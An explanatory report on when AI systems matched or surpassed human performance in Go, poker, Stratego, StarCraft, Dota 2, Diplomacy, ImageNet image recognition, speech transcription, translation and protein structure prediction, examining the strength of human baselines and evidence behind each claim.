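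These results show a weakness in Elo ratings, which assume that strength carries over from one opponent to another. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. The same problem could in principle affect the chain from Ke Jie to AlphaGo Zero, but Master's 60 wins don't depend on that chain because they were against people.

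The 2017 date therefore still holds for ordinary play, in which the opponent has not studied the program for hidden flaws. Nobody has published a test of the ring attack on AlphaGo, but people have used it to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A program with this flaw is superhuman only against opponents who do not know the attack.

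## How did AI fare in poker, StarCraft, Dota, Diplomacy and Stratego?

Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players cannot see one another's cards, and StarCraft, Dota 2 and Stratego hide much of what the opponent has. In Diplomacy the pieces are visible, but players negotiate in private and submit their moves in secret. AI overtook the best human players at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 and, on good evidence, at Stratego in 2025. No published result shows superhuman play in StarCraft II with human-like controls, in Dota 2 with its full rules, in Diplomacy with negotiation, or in contract bridge.

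### Why tree search alone fails

Minimax works in chess because the value of a position does not depend on how the players reached it. In poker it does. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round of betting and a player bets another 100. The opponent can pay 100 to call, which wins 200 if the bet was a bluff and loses 100 if it was not. If b is the share of such bets that are bluffs, calling is worth, on average,

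200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

Calling therefore makes money only if more than a third of the bets are bluffs. That share depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards, and the best bluffing rate depends on how often the opponent calls. A program cannot work out either number by looking ahead from the current position.

Strong poker players have to randomise, since an opponent can exploit someone who always bluffs or never does. Poker programs are usually designed to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns in each seat. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, because two of them can cause a third to lose, even unintentionally.

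Programs can still search, but they must allow for everything the opponent might be hiding. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, that means 1,326 possible two-card hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, it means more than 10^33 arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the search methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as hidden information grows, which ruled them out for Stratego.

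### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker programs learned to approximate an equilibrium through counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The University of Alberta's Polaris used it in 2007, according to Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The program makes many passes through the game tree, playing both sides. At each decision, it calculates every action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mix of actions. It adds up the regrets from all passes so far, and on the next pass it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

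Here is an example for one decision, with values in chips.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of the action | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret (the mix earns 1) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Round 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the action | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Regret (the mix earns −2) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total regret | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Round 3: probability | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

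After the first round only raising has a positive total, so the program always raises in the second. By then the other side has updated its strategy and punishes raises, so the program shifts towards calling. The finished strategy is the average over all rounds. After three rounds, that means folding 1/9 of the time, calling 1/3 and raising 5/9. In two-player poker this average approaches an equilibrium, even if the strategies in individual rounds keep swinging.

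The example assumes that the decision is equally likely to come up in every round. In a real game, the program weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that decision. The regret is called "counterfactual" because this probability is calculated as if the program had always made the choices that lead there.

### Poker by variant

The professional player Mike Caro wrote the first serious poker program, Orac. It reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983 but mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody officially documented its results, so Ellis could only place it between a first-time player and a top professional. Loki, from the University of Alberta, played better than the average person in 1997.

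Progress then depended on the variant. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, and its two-player form has about 10^14 decision points. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack, which raises the number to about 10^161 in the version used for the main matches. The table gives margins in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

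| Program | Variant | Human opponents | Hands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Limit, two players | 2 professionals | 4,000 | Won one session, lost two, drew one |
| Polaris, 2008 | Limit, two players | 6 professionals | 6,000 | Won three sessions, lost two, drew one |
| Claudico, 2015 | No-limit, two players | 4 professionals | 80,000 | Lost by 9.2; not significant at the 95% level |
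| Libratus, 2017 | No-limit, two players | 4 professionals | 120,000 | Won by 14.7; p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | No-limit, six players | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | Won by 4.8; p = 0.028 |

The Polaris matches reduced the role of luck by having two professionals play the same deals from opposite sides, so that good cards helped the people and the program equally. Ellis calls Polaris the first program that "statistically defeated" a group of professionals. That seems generous, because a program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least three of five decisive sessions half the time.

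In 2015, Cepheus, a later Alberta program, became practically unbeatable at limit hold'em. Its developers showed this without a match, by calculating that even a perfect opponent would win only about one big blind per 1,000 hands from it, too little to notice in a lifetime of play. Ellis counts the 18 years from Loki to Cepheus as the time from above-average to superhuman play. But a program can be better than the best people without being practically unbeatable, and programs could have become better than the best people at any time after 2008.

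In the no-limit matches, Claudico lost to four specialists, although its developers at Carnegie Mellon University called the result a statistical tie. It sometimes made strange bets, such as $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Its successor, Libratus, began with a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then solved the later part of each hand in more detail once it knew what the opponent had bet. Libratus beat all four of its opponents, and its margin is the clearest in the table.

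The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its winning margin was only about 1.9 standard errors above zero, even after its developers statistically removed much of the luck. However, its opponents were strong, and it beat them in six-player games, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average.

Counting from Orac, no-limit poker took 33 years and limit poker between 24 and 31. The full crossings must have taken longer, because Orac was already better than a beginner. A mistaken idea of what programs needed may have caused part of the delay. In the early 2000s, a professional, Gautam Rao, beat an Alberta program by exploiting its inability to adapt to him, and its developers concluded that a program would almost certainly have to model its opponents to surpass all human players. Cepheus didn't model its opponents, but it approximated the equilibrium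 so closely that they had almost nothing to exploit.

### Stratego

In Stratego, a piece's rank is hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in 2022, which placed it third on the site's all-time list. In 2025, Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues, scored 85% in a 20-game match, counting draws as half a win. DeepNash played whoever was available online, while Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings.

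Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had a probability of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer could study the program's play between games over three weeks. The researchers had told him that the program would not adapt to him, and they paid him extra for each win or draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought these conditions put the program at a large disadvantage.

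Attendees at the 2025 world championship then lost 38 of 40 demonstration games to Ataraxos. Three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, also lost every series they played against a version of the program, in series totalling over 200 games. This is good evidence of superhuman play, better than most game-playing programs have, although only one leading player has played it in a long match of the full game.

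The program handles hidden information with a neural network that predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. It draws possible arrangements from those predictions, plays each candidate move forward from them, and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that worked best. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. Better methods therefore seem to have mattered more than hardware in the three years between the two programs.

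### StarCraft and the dispute over speed

StarCraft players gather resources, build bases and command armies of up to hundreds of units, all in real time and with most of the map hidden. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. The period ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals. The evidence for the 1998 start date is weaker, since it comes from private discussions with programmers who thought that a bot could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out.

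The estimate also runs from the original StarCraft to its sequel, StarCraft II, and progress over that period was very uneven. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that no earlier bot had beaten even a strong casual player. Programs therefore seem to have spent about 18 years in the lower part of the range, then crossed most of the rest in roughly two years after DeepMind announced its project in November 2016.

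In December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both 5–0. TLO played a race (one of StarCraft's three factions) that he did not normally use. DeepMind (2019) said the games were played under professional match conditions, but players objected to AlphaStar's speed and to its ability to see everything in view of its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map.

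Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used recordings of the games to examine the complaint about AlphaStar's speed. In one game AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, but many of MaNa's actions were harmless key-tapping early in the game, while AlphaStar's bursts came in battles. Professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and one won a game while peaking at only 215. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding about 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached a rate of nearly 500 or more over five seconds, with perfect accuracy.

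In January 2019 MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. It had half as much training as the version that had beaten him 5–0, so the loss does not show how much the camera mattered. Vinyals and colleagues later found that AlphaStar was weaker when it had to control a camera and when its actions were limited more tightly. Raising the limit also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small movements instead of learning strategy. That result came from retraining AlphaStar in a simplified setting, so it does not show that the bursts of actions in December were unimportant.

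DeepMind answered the complaints by testing a new version on the game's European ladder in 2019. It had to view the map through the game's camera, could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting. Its opponents did not know who they were playing. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players, which would leave up to 180 people above it.

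The ladder result therefore shows that AlphaStar played at a professional level under fairly human conditions, but not that it was better than the best professionals. Its final version played only 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous games did not directly test whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could find a weakness. Korzekwa saw signs of weakness in ladder games that players attributed to AlphaStar, in which it trapped itself behind its own buildings and persisted with failing tactics.

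The only reported result against one of the very best players is informal. In a forum thread started by franzji (2019), one participant cites posts by TLO saying that AlphaStar beat Serral, then perhaps the best player in the world, 4–1 at a fan convention. Another says Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his shortcut keys. Even without that handicap, five games would be too few to show which was stronger.

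More recent work has not filled the gap. *JEV-Star* (2026) combined a StarCraft II controller with the language model GPT-6 and won all four of its completed games against the built-in computer players that do not cheat, including two at the highest non-cheating level. DeepMind's agent had already passed that level in 2018, before it played any professionals.

AI now has a much stronger claim to superhuman play in Generals.io, a simpler real-time game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture a hidden enemy base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial. Each player can make only one move every half second, so the program could not win by issuing more commands than a person can,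 although it may have used its turns more precisely. The game has only several thousand active players, so its best players have faced less competition than StarCraft professionals.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is played between two teams of five, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. In August 2018 OpenAI Five, a team of five bots, lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the game's world championship. Those games used a cut-back version of Dota 2, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. In April 2019 an improved OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

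The second match also had restricted rules. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of more than a hundred, and they could not use some items that give a player extra units to control. A person who has mastered the full roster loses much of that advantage when most of the heroes are unavailable. Vinyals and colleagues add that OpenAI Five used hand-written code for parts of the game and did not have to look through a camera. OpenAI gave the bots a reaction time of about a fifth of a second, close to a person's, but they read the state of the game directly instead of watching a screen.

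OpenAI then let the public play against the bots for several days. The bots won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games and lost 42. That figure is a share of games, although Vinyals and colleagues describe it as the share of online players defeated, and a professional team might also win nearly every game against the public. Some of the losses were to teams that had found a repeatable way to beat the bots.

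Straka and colleagues call OpenAI Five superhuman. That is plausible for the restricted version of Dota it played, though two games against the champions are weak evidence. OpenAI retired the system without testing it on the full set of heroes, so the claim does not extend to the game professionals play.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A program therefore has to persuade people and judge whom to trust, as well as choose good moves.

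Meta's Cicero (2022) had two parts. One used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and planned moves in response. The other, a language model, wrote messages that fitted the plan. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online Diplomacy league. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equal players would each receive 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

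That is strong play against a mixed field, but it falls far short of demonstrating superhuman skill. The league was not limited to the world's leading players, and its five-minute negotiation rounds left little time for the long conversations common in slower games. AI has gone further in the version without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus, another Meta program, had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

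## When did machines match people at recognising images and speech, and at translating?

Machines are usually said to have matched people at recognising images in 2015, at transcribing telephone speech in 2016 or 2017, and at translating news from Chinese into English in 2018. For all three tasks, researchers measured human performance with very few people, or with people who were not the best at the task. Later tests with better-trained people moved the date for images to 2020 or later, and professional translators did not support the claim that machines had matched people at translation.

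### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Its annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each photograph had one official label, and a program could name five categories for it. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label. A photograph labelled "desk" might also show a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, so a program that named all five would be correct.

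The figures to 2014 come from the contest organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

| Date | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |

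AlexNet was a deep convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. The runner-up in 2012 used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the 2011 winner. Most teams switched to convolutional networks in 2013. Over the whole period, the error rate fell by about a third a year on average.

### How thin the human baseline was

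The human error rate that Microsoft beat in February 2015, 5.1%, came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators label test images, using a screen that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs of each. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's, so in 2014 it did worse than the first annotator and better than the second.

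With 1,500 images, sampling error alone gives the 5.1% figure a 95% range of about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's February result of 4.94% is well inside that range, and its December result of 3.6% is below it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported the February result in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and cautioned that it did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

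The annotator's mistakes also suggest that people could achieve an error rate below 5.1%. About 24% of the mistakes came from not realising that the right category was on the list, and another 37% came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. Without the first group, the error rate would have been about 3.9%. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved very small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors.

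AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reported the first baseline for untrained humans. Five people, including staff and friends, classified images without a time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%.

### Three years or seven?

AI Impacts and Ellis used nearly the same contest results but assigned different meanings to the human scores.

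| Milestone | AI Impacts | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1998 or earlier | 2010 |
| Beginner | 2012, above the median of five untrained people | 2013, at about twice the 5.1% human error |
| Average person | Not dated | 2015, at the 5.1% human error |
| Superhuman | 2015, below the 5.1% human error | 2017, at half the 5.1% human error |

AI Impacts bases its figure of three years on these milestones, while Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts seven years from the first attempt to superhuman performance. It seems wrong to call an error rate of 5.1% average, since the annotator had practised on 500 images and the typical untrained person had an error rate of about 19%. But it is sensible to require a clear margin before calling a system superhuman, because the 5.1% figure is so uncertain.

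The three-year figure depends on which beginner is the starting point. The 2011 winner, with an accuracy of 74.2%, had already matched the weakest of the five untrained people, and starting from that person would make the crossing four years. No winner passed the strongest until 2014, and starting there would make it one year.

Programs crossed the human range quickly, whichever beginner one chooses, because the range was narrow. The median untrained person made just under four times as many errors as the trained annotator. If a program's error rate falls by a third each year, it covers that distance in about three years. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years of work before programs reached the untrained level.

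A simple model on Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, shows how a steady fall in error can have sudden effects. If people do a task until a machine makes fewer errors than they do, improving the machine brings no benefit before that point. Afterwards the benefit rises quickly, then levels off as fewer errors remain to be removed. The model assumes that everyone switches as soon as the machine is better, and that machines are no use as assistants before then.

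### New photographs and better-trained people

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) tested whether the models would score as well on new photographs. They collected 10,000 more from the same website and period and had crowdworkers check them by the original method. Accuracy with a single guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

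The models' ranking hardly changed on the new test, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy, so the models had not simply memorised the old one. The new photographs seem to have been a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A small change in how researchers filter photographs could therefore move a model from one side of the 5.1% line to the other.

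*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the new photographs were also harder for people. Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 images, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a dog expert. Each then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, with 100 example photographs of each category for reference. The researchers scored one guess per image, counting it as correct if it named anything that reviewers had accepted for that image. The table gives accuracy for the strongest model and three of the five people.

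| | Old images | New images | Old images, objects only | New images, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the new photographs, all five people scored within one point of their old result, while the best model lost almost six points. Person A, the weakest of the five, beat the best model on the new images despite clearly losing to it on the old ones. People did best on inanimate objects and worst on animals. Of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

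Three of the five had helped review the labels, so they had already seen the test images, although they waited six months before training. The other two, D and E, had not seen the images, and both still scored above the best model, though D led by only 0.2 points on the old images.

These results undermine the 2015 date. Shankar and colleagues found that all five people were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015. On the old images, only the best models of 2020 came close to the best person, whose lead was still statistically significant. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) put the top models above 97% on a similar measure and judged nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" to be correct answers. If the best of Shankar's five people represents the top of the human range, models took about eight to ten years to get there from untrained human level,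 rather than three. Even that may be too short, because Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to improve the human scores.

### Errors in the answer key

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the labels. The original annotators saw each photograph with one proposed category and judged whether it fitted, so they could accept a plausible label without considering a better one. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) asked people about several labels for each image. For nearly 40% of images, people chose another label at least as often as the official one.

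*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the photographs by showing five raters up to eight candidate labels at once. The official labels matched the new ones more often than older models did, but less often than the best models of 2020 did. Progress also looked slower on the new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each point gained on the official labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, and among the stronger half only 0.51.

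The "desktop computer" category helps to explain the difference. Its photographs nearly always also show a monitor, a keyboard or a desk. A system that recognised every object and picked one correct label at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which object the official label tends to name. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases. Recht's new test might not have exposed this, because it used the same labelling method as the original.

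The most thorough relabelling is reported in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately. The paper found that about 12% of the 50,000 official validation labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 categories. The contest organisers had estimated an error rate of only 0.3%.

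These errors give a large advantage to models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Volkov and colleagues report that one such model, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the official labels, excluding images with no valid category. About 8.6% of those labels are wrong, so a system that gave only correct answers could have scored at most 91.4%. EVA-02 almost reached that score despite some real mistakes. Its results on the separate groups of images imply that it matched the official label on at least a third of the images where that label was wrong. In some of these cases, it may have simply confused similar species, as the original annotators did. Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, but raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by 5.1 points to 77.6%.

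Label errors also account for most of the images that models still miss. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images for which relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had the wrong official label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. ImageNet is therefore no longer a good test of whether the best models recognise images better than the best people.

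### Where human and machine vision still differ

Models have largely caught up with people at recognising distorted photographs, a task at which people used to be clearly better. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and models on six kinds of artificial distortion that were probably absent from the models' training data. The best models matched or slightly beat people on images broken into mosaics or glitches, and usually beat them when parts of the image were covered or the lighting was altered. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which covered the image with vertical lines.

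Models and people score closer together when naming the type of distortion in an image. In *DistortBench* (2026), the best of 18 models scored 61.9%, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote of the human participants. The group's lead over the model is uncertain, because the majority-vote score is based on only 233 images and has a 95% range of 59.4% to 71.5%.

People have a much clearer lead on some tasks that they find easy. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an object in one picture reappeared in another. Models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored more than 25 points below the human baseline of 100%. That baseline came from a single evaluator, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the test. But *BabyVision* (2026) found a similar weakness in later models on tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve, such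 as following a line, telling shapes apart and continuing a simple visual pattern.

### Telephone speech

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They align the system's transcript with a correct one, then count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the correct transcript, the rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "the meeting starts at ten tomorrow" and the system writes "the meeting started at tomorrow", it has substituted one word and deleted one. Its error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

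The best-known claims of human parity used Switchboard, a set of recorded phone calls between strangers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for its system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

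IBM then measured human transcribers again and found much lower error rates. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome for the best of three transcribers, after a quality check. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017, matching IBM's human figure. The new measurements therefore moved the date when machines matched people on Switchboard by less than a year, but on CallHome the 2016 system made about 60% more errors than IBM's best transcriber.

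Neither set of calls represents speech in general, and commercial systems still made many errors on ordinary speech three years after the Switchboard claims. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

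*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared British listeners with speech systems on speech in background noise and through face masks. The large version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, while the listeners beat all the other systems. On this evidence, the best systems passed ordinary listeners in many difficult conditions some years after 2017, though professional transcribers are a higher standard.

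### Translation

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the translations one sentence at a time, and Microsoft's best systems met the definition.

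In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk retested the claim. They showed professional translators the same system's output alongside a human translation and asked which was better, both for single sentences and for whole documents. The translators compared adequacy, which is how well a translation preserves the meaning, and fluency, which they judged from the English alone.

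| Judged on | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The machine's lead on adequacy for single sentences was not statistically significant, and judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names, which only a reader of the whole document can notice. Using professional judges also affected the result, since they preferred the human translations for fluency even when they saw one sentence at a time.

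In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another problem with the test. Half of its Chinese text had been translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler than original Chinese writing, and so easier for a machine to translate back into English. When they kept only the text first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

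*Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) made a stronger claim for English-to-Czech news translation. Judges who saw the surrounding text found that the system preserved meaning better than a professional agency's translations, although they still found the human versions more fluent. So even within news translation, the result depends on the languages and on whether judges are scoring meaning or fluency.

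The annual evaluation at WMT, the main conference on machine translation, now includes large language models as well as dedicated translation systems. Its organisers subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, and those of 2025 *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The 2025 subtitle suggests that ordinary test texts no longer separate the best systems well. This does not show that machines have passed the best human translators. To test that, those translators would need to translate the harder texts under the same conditions as the machines.

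## Did protein structure prediction have a human range to cross?

Protein structure prediction has no human score comparable to those in photo labeling or translation, where people and machines can do the same task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the task is to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids. Researchers judge predictions against laboratory measurements of the real protein. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 came close to matching those measurements in 2020, but there were no ratings of human beginners, experts and champions to compare it with as the technology improved.

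### The blind test

In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. To rule this out, scientists led by John Moult set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not published. Research groups submit predicted structures, called models, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory structures without knowing which group made each model. In the 2020 round, automatic servers had 72 hours for each protein, while other groups usually had three weeks, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede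 and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

CASP's main measure for single proteins is the GDT score (global distance test), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the laboratory structure and compare the position of one carbon atom from each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages.

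Suppose a model of a protein with 100 amino acids has 45 of these atoms within 1 Å, 70 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is (45 + 70 + 85 + 100) / 4 = 75. A model with half the protein exactly right and the other half more than 8 Å out of place would score 50.

As a rough guide, a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Lupas and colleagues put the accuracy of laboratory structures at 95. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect a practical ceiling of about 90 because the measurements contain errors.

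### Scores by round

The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative whose structure is known. In 1994, predictions for them were essentially random. They improved over the next few rounds, but then overall progress nearly stopped for more than a decade.

| Round | Predicted contacts that were correct | Best scores on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2014 | About 20% | Little net change |
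| 2016 | 47% | About 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | Over 60 |
| 2020 | No further gain | About 85 |

The middle column measures an intermediate step, predicting which parts of the chain touch each other. Its figures for 2016 and 2018 come from an overview of the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). The review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives slightly higher figures, 26.7% for 2014 and 74.4% for 2018.

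In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all 96 targets, easy and hard, and other groups beat it on only four. This leap can't be converted into years of progress at the earlier pace, as the leap in Go could, because the earlier pace was close to zero.

Even during the standstill, programs occasionally did very well. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* shows a model from the 2004 round with a typical error of 1.5 Å, equivalent to a GDT score of roughly 90. The model came near laboratory accuracy on one protein 16 years before AlphaFold 2 did so on most of them. Methods of that period relied on simplified physics and had some successes with small proteins, but they did not scale to larger ones.

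### The ideas behind each step

The most reliable early method was to use the known structure of a related protein as a template. This works because proteins with a common ancestor usually keep the same fold even when their sequences have drifted far apart. Better search tools found increasingly distant relatives, but they didn't help with proteins that had no relatives of known structure.

For those, researchers turned to co-evolution. Suppose positions 10 and 60 of a chain touch in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 10, the protein may work better with a smaller one at position 60, so over many generations the two positions tend to change together. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins, find positions that vary together and predict that they touch.

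For many years this worked poorly because two positions can vary together without touching. If position 10 touches 60 and 60 touches 90, then 10 and 90 will also vary together, although they may be far apart. From about 2010, new statistical methods considered all pairs of positions at once, which separated direct links from indirect ones. These methods account for most of the improvement in contact prediction by 2016. But they needed at least several hundred related sequences, and 47% was still too low to improve the final structures much.

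Deep learning drove the next step. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, date its first use at CASP to 2012, but it had no large effect until 2018. A table of every pair of positions in a protein resembles an image, so researchers could use the convolutional networks that had worked for photographs. These networks could also estimate the distance between two positions, which gives much more information about the protein's shape than whether they touch.

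*Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes the first AlphaFold, which competed in 2018. AlphaFold turned the predicted distances into a score for any possible shape of the chain, then adjusted the chain to get the best score. It had the most accurate results overall but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Hou's group also used predicted distances and came third of 98, so DeepMind was not the only group behind the 2018 improvement.

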